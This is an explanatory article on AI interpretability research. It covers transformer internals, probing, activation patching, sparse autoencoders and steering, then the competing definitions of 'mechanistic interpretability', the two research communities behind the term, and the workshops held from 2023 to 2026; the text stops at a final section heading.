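# Shared Definitions, Benchmarks and Goals in AI Interpretability Research

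## What interpretability researchers study and how

Interpretability research explains how a trained AI model produces its outputs. It usually studies neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set automatically by a training procedure. Developers can design this procedure without understanding the network it produces, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases they do not understand it. Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal computations, though researchers dispute the scope of the label. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,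 2026) reports that the field's scope and standards are still evolving.

### Inside a language model

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a good language model continues with "Rome". Such a model is most likely a transformer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

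The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is assigned a vector, or list of numbers, from a table of weights. Weights are numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights for a particular prompt, so changing the prompt to "The Louvre is in" changes the activations but not the weights.

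A transformer consists of layers, and each layer adds two things to every token's vector:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of its feed-forward block. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "in", a head computes a share for every token up to that point, and the shares add up to one. It then transforms each token's vector and outputs the sum, weighted by the shares. A head with a large share on "Colosseum" therefore carries information about the building to the position where the model predicts the next word. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple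 non-linear function (ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero) and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for the numbers that come out of the non-linear function, though other writers use the word more loosely.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector at "in" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities: token $t$ with logit $z_t$ gets probability $e^{z_t}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Because heads and feed-forward blocks all add their outputs to the same sum, a researcher can split the logit of "Rome" into contributions from each component if the normalisation steps between layers are held fixed.

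Components also work in sequence. Rai and colleagues describe a small model that processes a sentence about "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later processes "Mr D" again. One head stores, at the position of "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". At the later "D", a second head uses this information to raise the logit of "urs". A group of components that work together in this way is called a circuit, though the word has other senses too.

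### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. Suppose the question is whether a layer contains the information that a text is Python code. A researcher runs many texts through the model, some of them code and some not, saves the activation vector $h$ for each, and fits

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ a learned constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output $p$ is the probe's estimate that the text is code. High accuracy on texts kept out of the fitting means that the information is there and easy to extract.

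A probe can detect a property in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. Rai and colleagues warn that probing establishes a correlation between activations and a property, not a causal relation. A more complex classifier makes this problem worse, because it may compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Probing also finds only the properties researchers choose to look for. It is older than mechanistic interpretability, and linguists and computer scientists used it extensively to look for things like parts of speech.

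### Activation patching

To find out what the model uses, researchers change an activation and watch the output. The crude method is ablation, which sets the activation to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why this is imprecise, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The prompt's activations represent the landmark, that the sentence is in English, and that it is about a location, so setting them to zero disturbs all three at once.

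Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another prompt. The researcher picks a clean prompt ("The Colosseum is in") and a corrupted one that differs only in the landmark ("The Louvre is in"). The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and checks how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". Repeating this for every component shows where in the model the landmark affects the output.

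Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual score for a component $k$:

$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M_{\text{patched}}^{(k)}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

$M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted prompt, and $M_{\text{patched}}^{(k)}$ is the model with the clean activation restored at $k$ only. $F$ is a metric of the output, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The score is the metric with one clean activation restored minus the metric without it. For example, if the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" were −4 in the corrupted run and +2 after the patch, the score would be 6.

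Not every paper reports this quantity. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a paper on how language models count characters, divides the same difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If the clean run in the example is at +5, the gap is 9 and the score is 0.67 rather than 6. The choice of $F$ matters more than this normalization. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that varying the metric and the corruption method could lead to different interpretability results.

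Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting corrupted activations into a clean run. Restoring a clean activation (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one (noising) tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Users who don't choose a direction get their software's default, which is noising in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for examining the models that score answers during AI training. The terminology is also confusing, since the literature also refers to patching as causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, and "causal tracing" sometimes means one particular variant.

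Whatever the direction, the result reflects only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre cannot reveal a component that promotes city names in general, because the correct answer to both prompts is a city.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A researcher who probes or patches must first choose a unit to examine. A single neuron is often a poor choice, though it seems the natural one, because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

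The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. (A feature is, roughly, a unit of what the network represents, though definitions differ.) A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to fit five features into two dimensions. If five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds cos 72°, about 0.31, to the reading for each neighbour. It adds about −0.81 to the readings for the other two features. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset before the ReLU cancels the 0.31. When several features are active together, the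 errors add up. If features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any input, this happens rarely enough that the benefit of storing more features outweighs the errors.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two neurons can represent two features without any overlap, but if the features' directions run diagonally to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons, which seems right.

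### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, a method that finds more directions than there are dimensions might recover them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common attempt. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it computes

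$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

where $x$ is the activation vector from the language model and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. $M$ is a learned matrix whose rows $f_i$ are the directions in the dictionary, $M^{\top}$ is its transpose, $b$ is a learned vector of offsets, and $c_i$ says how strongly direction $i$ is present. The dictionary is $R$ times as large as $x$ is long. For Pythia-70M, a small open model with 512 numbers in its residual stream, $R = 2$ gives 1,024 directions. Training minimises the loss

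$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the $c_i$, weighted by the constant $\alpha$. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input by using all the directions at once. The directions, which are the rows of $M$, have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by lengthening them and lowering the coefficients.

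The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. If an activation consists of one dictionary direction at strength $s$, the loss for a coefficient $c$ is $(s - c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is smallest at $c = s - \alpha/2$ rather than at $c = s$. Rai and colleagues list several later designs that avoid this underestimate, including one that drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest coefficients. Many newer SAEs also learn separate matrices for encoding and decoding.

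Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Sharkey and colleagues explain that researchers often prefer this word because "feature" already has several meanings, and because calling a unit a latent doesn't imply that it matches anything the model uses. Some latents seem to respond to one specific thing. Cunningham and colleagues found one that was active almost only on apostrophes, and when they removed it from the activations, the model's logit for a following "s" fell most. They also had a language model describe each latent and use the description to predict where the latent would be active. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.57 for the best of the first five latents in one layer and −0.11 for the worst. On average, latents scored higher than neurons and other decompositions, but the advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer.

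Reconstruction is a weak point of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output:

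$$h' = h + s\,v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering vector, and $s$ is a number that sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by averaging the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtracting one average from the other. They can also use the direction $w$ from a probe or the direction $f_i$ of an SAE latent. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

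Sharkey and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that at least some concepts correspond to directions in activation space. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because a vector can change the output without resembling anything that arises in the model on ordinary prompts. Lan and colleagues add that steering may work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop it, and they recommend testing it on diverse benchmarks.

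### What definitions, benchmarks and reporting norms are for

A shared definition ensures that people who use the same word mean the same thing. A benchmark gives everyone the same task and scoring, so that a higher score reflects a better method rather than an easier test. A reporting norm lists what a paper must disclose so that others can check and repeat the work. A well-known example from biology is MIAME, which sets out the minimum that a report on a microarray experiment (which measures the activity of many genes at once) must contain.

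An example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how two groups can study the same model and disagree without either making a mistake. In it, component C produces the right answer only if components A and B both work correctly. The first group restores clean activations one component at a time in a corrupted run. Restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so the group reports a circuit that consists of C alone. The second group puts corrupted activations into a clean run, finds that corrupting any of the three components breaks the behaviour, and reports all three. If either A or B is enough for C, the results swap. Readers could work out why the lists differ if both papers stated the direction of patching. Further experiments won't settle whether A and B belong to "the circuit", because that depends on how the term is defined. A benchmark built on models with known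 circuits could at least measure how often each procedure misses a component.

A real dispute of this sort concerns small networks trained to combine the elements of a finite group, such as the possible rearrangements of five objects. Lan and colleagues recount that two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism, and that a third paper found both partly right but not comparable because of their methods. The third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), more modestly claims "a step towards unifying" the earlier explanations, and it covers many networks trained on the same task rather than one identical network. Wu and colleagues tested their explanation unusually strictly, by turning it into a mathematical proof of how accurate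 a network must be. For 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They could derive no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

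## What "mechanistic" means and why two communities use it differently

Interpretability researchers also disagree about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Some use the term for a kind of explanation, and others for the work of a particular group of people. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four senses of the term, two technical and two cultural.

### Four senses and a stricter demand

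In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some of the variables in a model (the causes) into others (the effects). The research may explain only part of the path from input to output, but it must explain that part in terms of the network's intermediate activations. Comparing inputs with outputs isn't enough, nor is finding that an activation correlates with something in the input.

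In the broad technical sense, "mechanistic" research is any research that describes a model's internals, such as its activations or weights, whether or not it establishes causation.

In the narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic" describes any work by the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors. They place authors in this community if they entered the field through it or through the AI alignment movement, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They place authors in the NLP (natural language processing) interpretability community if they have close ties to the interpretability researchers around the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The researcher Jacob Andreas wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

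In the broad cultural sense, the term means all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

Atticus Geiger, Aaron Mueller and others have argued for a stricter definition than any of these, under which an explanation is mechanistic only if it traces a complete causal path from the model's input, through its activations, to its output. Few have adopted it. One reason, which Saphra and Wiegreffe give in the slides for their talk, is that it would exclude the work on induction heads, which is some of the best known in the field.

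### Four test cases

The pair of heads that completes "Mr Dursley" in the earlier example is an example of induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in a March 2022 report. Given the text "ABABA", such heads find the token that followed an earlier "A", and the model predicts "B". This is a causal account in terms of activations, so it counts as mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete causal account would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting another one.

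A linear probe that detects Python code in a model's activations is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, because it reads activations, but not in the narrow technical sense, because it shows only a correlation. Researchers can test for causation by removing the information the probe found and checking whether the model gets worse at its task, as Yanai Elazar and colleagues did in 2021. In the narrow cultural sense, whether a probe is mechanistic depends on who trained it. Saphra and Wiegreffe count the linear probes of Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) as mechanistic interpretability, and those that Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues trained on translation models in 2017 as NLP interpretability.

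A saliency map highlights the pixels of an image that matter most to a classifier's output. The usual method computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The map connects input to output and leaves out everything in between, so it is not mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. The broad technical sense is harder to apply, because computing the map requires the network's weights but the result describes pixels. In the cultural sense, "mechanistic" was supposed to exclude saliency maps in particular, yet researchers in the mechanistic interpretability community have since adopted related gradient-based methods.

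In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. They used activation patching, which they called causal tracing, to find where the model retrieves a fact, and then edited the model. The tracing step meets the narrow technical definition, but it doesn't give a complete path. Barez and colleagues use a similar result, a feed-forward block that retrieves facts about Paris, to show how an explanation can capture one causal pathway and miss others.

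In a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, classed activation patching as mechanistic and ROME as not, even though he credited the ROME paper with activation patching. Jesse Vig and colleagues, and Geiger and colleagues, had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Nanda's guide offered no strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, and he wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, though one could defend his classification on the ground that editing a fact doesn't explain anything.

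| Sense | Induction heads | Linear probe | Saliency map | Activation patching in ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete causal path | No | No | No | No |
| Narrow technical | Yes | Only with a causal test | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | Debatable | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Yes | Depends on the authors | Originally no | Disputed |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How two communities formed

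NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in November 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. These researchers studied individual neurons, attention heads and layers, sometimes with causal interventions. A few of them called the algorithms inside a network "mechanisms".

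Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image models at OpenAI. Vision dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra found that at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), more than three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, and a series of papers from 2016 onwards had cast doubt on them. In March 2020 Olah and his colleagues published the first of their Circuits articles on the website Distill, aiming to understand the "*mechanistic* implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Olah has since confirmed that he chose the term to set this work apart from saliency methods. This was a real distinction in vision, where few others were analysing networks in this way.

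The contrast made less sense for language models. Several Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and in December 2021 started a new series of articles on transformers. In it, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, comparing it to reverse-engineering a compiled program. But the NLP community had already been looking inside language models for five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting confusion a historical accident.

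The comparison with reverse engineering doesn't settle which methods count as mechanistic. The organisers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in 2024 wrote that researchers "often" work by examining weights and activations. Nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first looking inside it, and many authors came to treat looking inside as sufficient. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the broad technical sense arose this way, which seems plausible.

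The cultural senses have more to do with where people talked. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often came because they believed language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community was growing. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that people on the forums may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence for a lack of interest.

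### Complaints of rediscovery

Self-described mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at academic conferences in 2023, and NLP researchers complained on social media that some of the work wasn't new. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed one paper as important but wrote that it failed to engage with about five years of research on its topics. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in a post on autoencoders had already appeared elsewhere.

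There is decent evidence for the complaint. NLP researchers were computing sparse, interpretable versions of word vectors in 2018, five years before sparse autoencoders became a focus of mechanistic interpretability. They had also already raised some of the objections to sparse autoencoders, such as the lack of causal evidence, against probes. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a paper published two years after the technique was first used on neural networks. Induction heads are a better example of a new contribution. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, but Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that Olsson and colleagues went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact.

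Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the NLP interpretability community by their own rule for sorting authors. They published *Mechanistic?* at BlackboxNLP, in a volume that Belinkov co-edited, and they cite their own earlier papers as part of the NLP tradition. They also classify some papers as mechanistic interpretability even though those papers' authors don't use the term. This doesn't make their history wrong. They thank both Olah and Nanda for discussing the paper with them, though this doesn't mean that either endorsed it.

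Replies from the mechanistic side are scattered and mostly indirect, and none of those described here answers the specific complaints about who did what first. Nanda conceded, in connection with a panel at BlackboxNLP in 2023, that his community's turn towards academic conferences hadn't extended to specialised NLP venues. One deterrent was an ACL policy on preprints, which has since changed. In a short history of the field, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the earliest systematic attempts to work out what happens inside neural networks. He adds that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic inevitably colours his view. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that mechanistic researchers defended themselves by arguing that their detailed focus on mechanisms gave deeper insight, but don't name anyone who did.

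Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also cite *Mechanistic?* for the claim that both communities share the goal of AI safety, but this misreads the paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that social responsibility, curiosity and a wish for better tools motivate both groups, and they link the concern about catastrophic risk to the mechanistic interpretability community.

NLP researchers increasingly adopted the label anyway, partly to show they were engaging with the new community and partly because it attracted students and funding. This produced the broad cultural sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe titled one part of their paper "We are all mechanistic now", which overstates how far the label had spread. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for 2024 and found 960 publications under "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". They caution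 that such searches miss blog posts and relevant papers that don't use the term.

### Attempts at a fixed definition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses a technical definition, under which an explanation of a neural network counts as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The paper mentions but does not adopt the view, held by some philosophers and sociologists, that a science is whatever its scientists do, which would make the cultural senses of "mechanistic" legitimate.

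A "model-level" explanation is about the network alone. A language model only outputs probabilities for the next token. A chatbot also needs a procedure that picks a token, and it may use tools or several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this combination a system. Someone who explains an answer by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is explaining the system, so this is not mechanistic interpretability.

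All four test cases meet the model-level condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this condition reflects the history of the field and that causal explanations of whole systems are conceivable. They also acknowledge the drawback that people interact with systems rather than with bare models. An explanation of a single next-token prediction may reveal little about an AI agent that works through a long task with tools.

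"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an everyday counterexample in which someone explains that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but the aether does not exist.

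Attention heads certainly exist, because designers put them there, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that there may be no clear test for whether a feature is real. They rely on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were badly wrong. By the same reasoning, if an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, its features are probably real.

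This argument supports only explanations that succeed at every layer, and few do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite one that does, an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). They note that other explanations are less successful layer by layer, and that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the dispute over group-operation networks, which Jaburi helped investigate, to show how hard it can be to choose between explanations that both look valid. The ontic condition also makes the definition depend on what people believe. Researchers can accept a circuit built from SAE latents as mechanistic only if they think the latents correspond to real features.

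An explanation is "causal-mechanistic" if it gives a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations by correlation (ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks), by purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) and by general law (a metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated). A causal-mechanistic explanation of the rod's expansion is that heat makes its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. Linear probes fail this condition because they only establish correlations, and saliency maps fail because they skip what happens between input and output.

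Taken literally, however, the ban on gaps excludes induction heads and ROME's causal tracing, as does the demand for a complete causal path. This is awkward because Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the condition as a description of what researchers in the field already do. Even their explanation of the metal rod has a gap, since it omits that stronger vibration pushes atoms apart only because the forces between them resist compression more than stretching.

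A sensible way to save the condition is to specify what needs explaining. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a particular behaviour and set of examples. The account of induction heads may have no gaps if it only has to explain how a head finds the token that followed the earlier "A", and not why the model outputs "B".

"Falsifiable" means that the explanation yields testable predictions. The account of induction heads, for example, implies that disabling those heads will make a model worse at continuing repeated patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss this condition least, and it does the least to separate mechanistic interpretability from other kinds. It rules out vague claims, such as that a neuron has something to do with law, but a probe can also fail on new texts, and a saliency map implies that covering the highlighted pixels should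 change the output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition doesn't rank kinds of research. They think it highly plausible that some of the work it excludes, including the study of chains of thought, is useful in practice.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability more loosely, as studying a network's inner computations and turning them into algorithms that people can understand. Induction heads fit this definition well. A linear probe doesn't fit its literal wording, because it reads off a property without describing an algorithm. But their classification of methods includes purely observational ones, such as visualising activations or gradients, and they note that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic. In practice, this brings their definition close to the broad technical sense. They also call mechanistic interpretability post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply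 it to a model after training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead present it as an alternative to post-hoc interpretability, a label they reserve for explanations that merely seem to correlate with a model's behaviour.

Neither definition seems to have caught on, though the evidence comes from only a handful of papers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reuse the four conditions in *Evaluating Explanations*, but that is their own work. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, an applied paper from December 2025, takes its definition from a 2024 article by the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook and from the review by Rai and colleagues. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim simply as uncovering the mechanisms underlying a network's behaviour.

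*From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that describes internal variables and causal pathways and is "localized, compositional, predictive on new examples, and testable by interventions". This definition overlaps with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's on causation and testing, and like theirs, it excludes saliency maps and linear probes unless researchers add further evidence. It doesn't require an unbroken causal chain, so induction heads and ROME's causal tracing can qualify.

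## The workshops and joint papers meant to build common ground

Researchers don't have to adopt a definition that one paper proposes, so they have also looked for agreement at workshops and in papers with authors from many organisations.

### The 2024 workshop in Vienna

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Most of its seven organisers worked at universities, including Fazl Barez at Oxford, Mor Geva at Tel Aviv and Max Tegmark at MIT, while Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind. They wrote in their call for papers that much of the field's work still happened in "relatively disparate circles". Industry and academia seemed to them to be working separately, with slightly different notation and terminology. They wanted to bring the two together and clarify the field's goals.

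The organisers observed that recent papers had proposed different metrics for validating an interpretation, and asked which ones the field should use. They also invited position papers on questions such as "what is a feature?". Researchers submitted more than 140 papers, according to a figure the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop published the following year, and the organisers accepted 93. Reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop. The published criteria didn't include whether a paper used its terms the same way as other papers.

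The programme included an hour-long panel and three invited talks, one of them given by Chris Olah over a video link. The four panellists were Atticus Geiger, an advocate of the strictest definition of "mechanistic"; Naomi Saphra, who published *Mechanistic?* with Sarah Wiegreffe later that year; Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind.

The question about metrics attracted research. Judging by their titles, three of the five prize-winning papers were about how to test or measure interpretations. One proposed hypothesis tests for circuits, another measured progress in dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders) on models that play board games, and a third examined problems with counterfactuals. The workshop's website lists the papers, prizes and schedule, but no recommended metric or agreed definitions.

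### BlackboxNLP and the New England meetings

The NLP interpretability community had tried to start a conversation seven months earlier. The sixth BlackboxNLP workshop, held in Singapore on 7 December 2023, included a panel discussion (BlackboxNLP, 2023). Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the organisers invited mechanistic researchers onto the panel to bridge the gap between the communities, and that the panel discussed the divide. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the organisers, also publicly urged mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues. He argued that meeting at the same conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about methods.

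Saphra and Wiegreffe write that BlackboxNLP and the ACL struggled to attract mechanistic researchers, who preferred machine-learning conferences and new workshops of their own, such as the one in Vienna. So although the Vienna workshop's organisers intended it to connect separate groups of researchers, it also gave mechanistic researchers another reason to stay away from the older venues.

BlackboxNLP leaves a more formal record. It accepted 29 full papers and 17 "non-archival" extended abstracts from 66 submissions. Non-archival work isn't formally published by the workshop, so its authors can publish it elsewhere. BlackboxNLP has since added a shared task, in which teams test their methods on a common benchmark.

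The New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop is a smaller regional meeting held every year since 2024. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) describes the first as a workshop for academic and industry researchers who live and work in the region. Its senior organisers included David Bau of Northeastern University and Max Tegmark. Participants could submit abstracts of up to 500 words on unfinished or published work. The programme (NEMI, 2024) had two panels, one on how mechanistic interpretability could help keep AI safe and the other on the state of the field, with Belinkov among the speakers.

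NEMI seems to have mixed the two communities better than most meetings. The senior programme committee of NEMI (2025) included Jacob Andreas, who had joked about researchers reinventing probing, and that of NEMI (2026) included Saphra. The 2025 meeting opened with Lee Sharkey's keynote, "Mech Interp: Where should we go from here?", and reserved time for matching attendees into teams. In another keynote, Ekdeep Singh Lubana discussed the implicit assumptions that constrain mechanistic interpretability.

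NEMI has brought the communities together without defining "mechanistic interpretability", the name they share. Its 2026 call for submissions is open to work "on all aspects of interpretability", which fits the broad cultural sense of "mechanistic" but not the narrower ones.

The third NEMI workshop, at Boston University on 14 August 2026, received over 100 submissions and had nearly 300 attendees, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). A recurring theme was whether interpretability can be considered a science. Professors from the region held a panel on how interpretability could help the natural sciences and what its researchers could learn from them. The sponsors were Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and the Enigma Project, a neuroscience and AI initiative at Stanford. This account comes from the host university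 and lists the topics discussed, but it doesn't report any conclusions.

### NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026

The Vienna workshop's second edition took place on 7 December 2025 at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. It drew over 600 attendees, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition. Between the first two editions, ICML 2025 hosted a separate workshop on "actionable" interpretability. An attendee reports in *Is interpretability for control or for science* that its closing panel took a question on how to interest other fields in the work.

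The organisers' descriptions of the field became broader with each edition of the series. In 2024 the organisers defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network's algorithms "into human-understandable mechanisms". The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked for papers that advance "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This is close to the broad technical sense, since it requires researchers to look inside a network but not to find an algorithm or a cause. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for 2026 defines the subject as "the study of how neural networks function", which, read literally, doesn't require looking inside a network.

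These descriptions come from calls and proposals written to attract papers and support, so they should not be read as carefully worded definitions. The 2025 organisers said they took "an expansive view" of what furthers the field. Still, a workshop meant to be open to everyone has a reason to keep its definition loose, which makes it poorly suited to settling what the definition should be.

The third edition was planned for Seoul in July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme around a debate between pragmatic approaches, which aim at measurable usefulness on practical problems, and ambitious ones, which aim at full understanding of networks. This was a disagreement about the purpose of the research, whereas in 2024 the organisers had emphasised differences in notation, terminology and validation. The 2026 proposal predates the event, so it shows what the two wanted people to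 discuss but not whether anyone changed their mind.

The workshops also changed their rules on earlier publication. The Vienna workshop turned away papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. For Seoul, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) welcomed work at any stage, including papers accepted to ICML's main conference. Accepting such papers helps people see each other's best work, but their terms and methods are mostly settled before the workshop.

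### Mathematicians at IPAM

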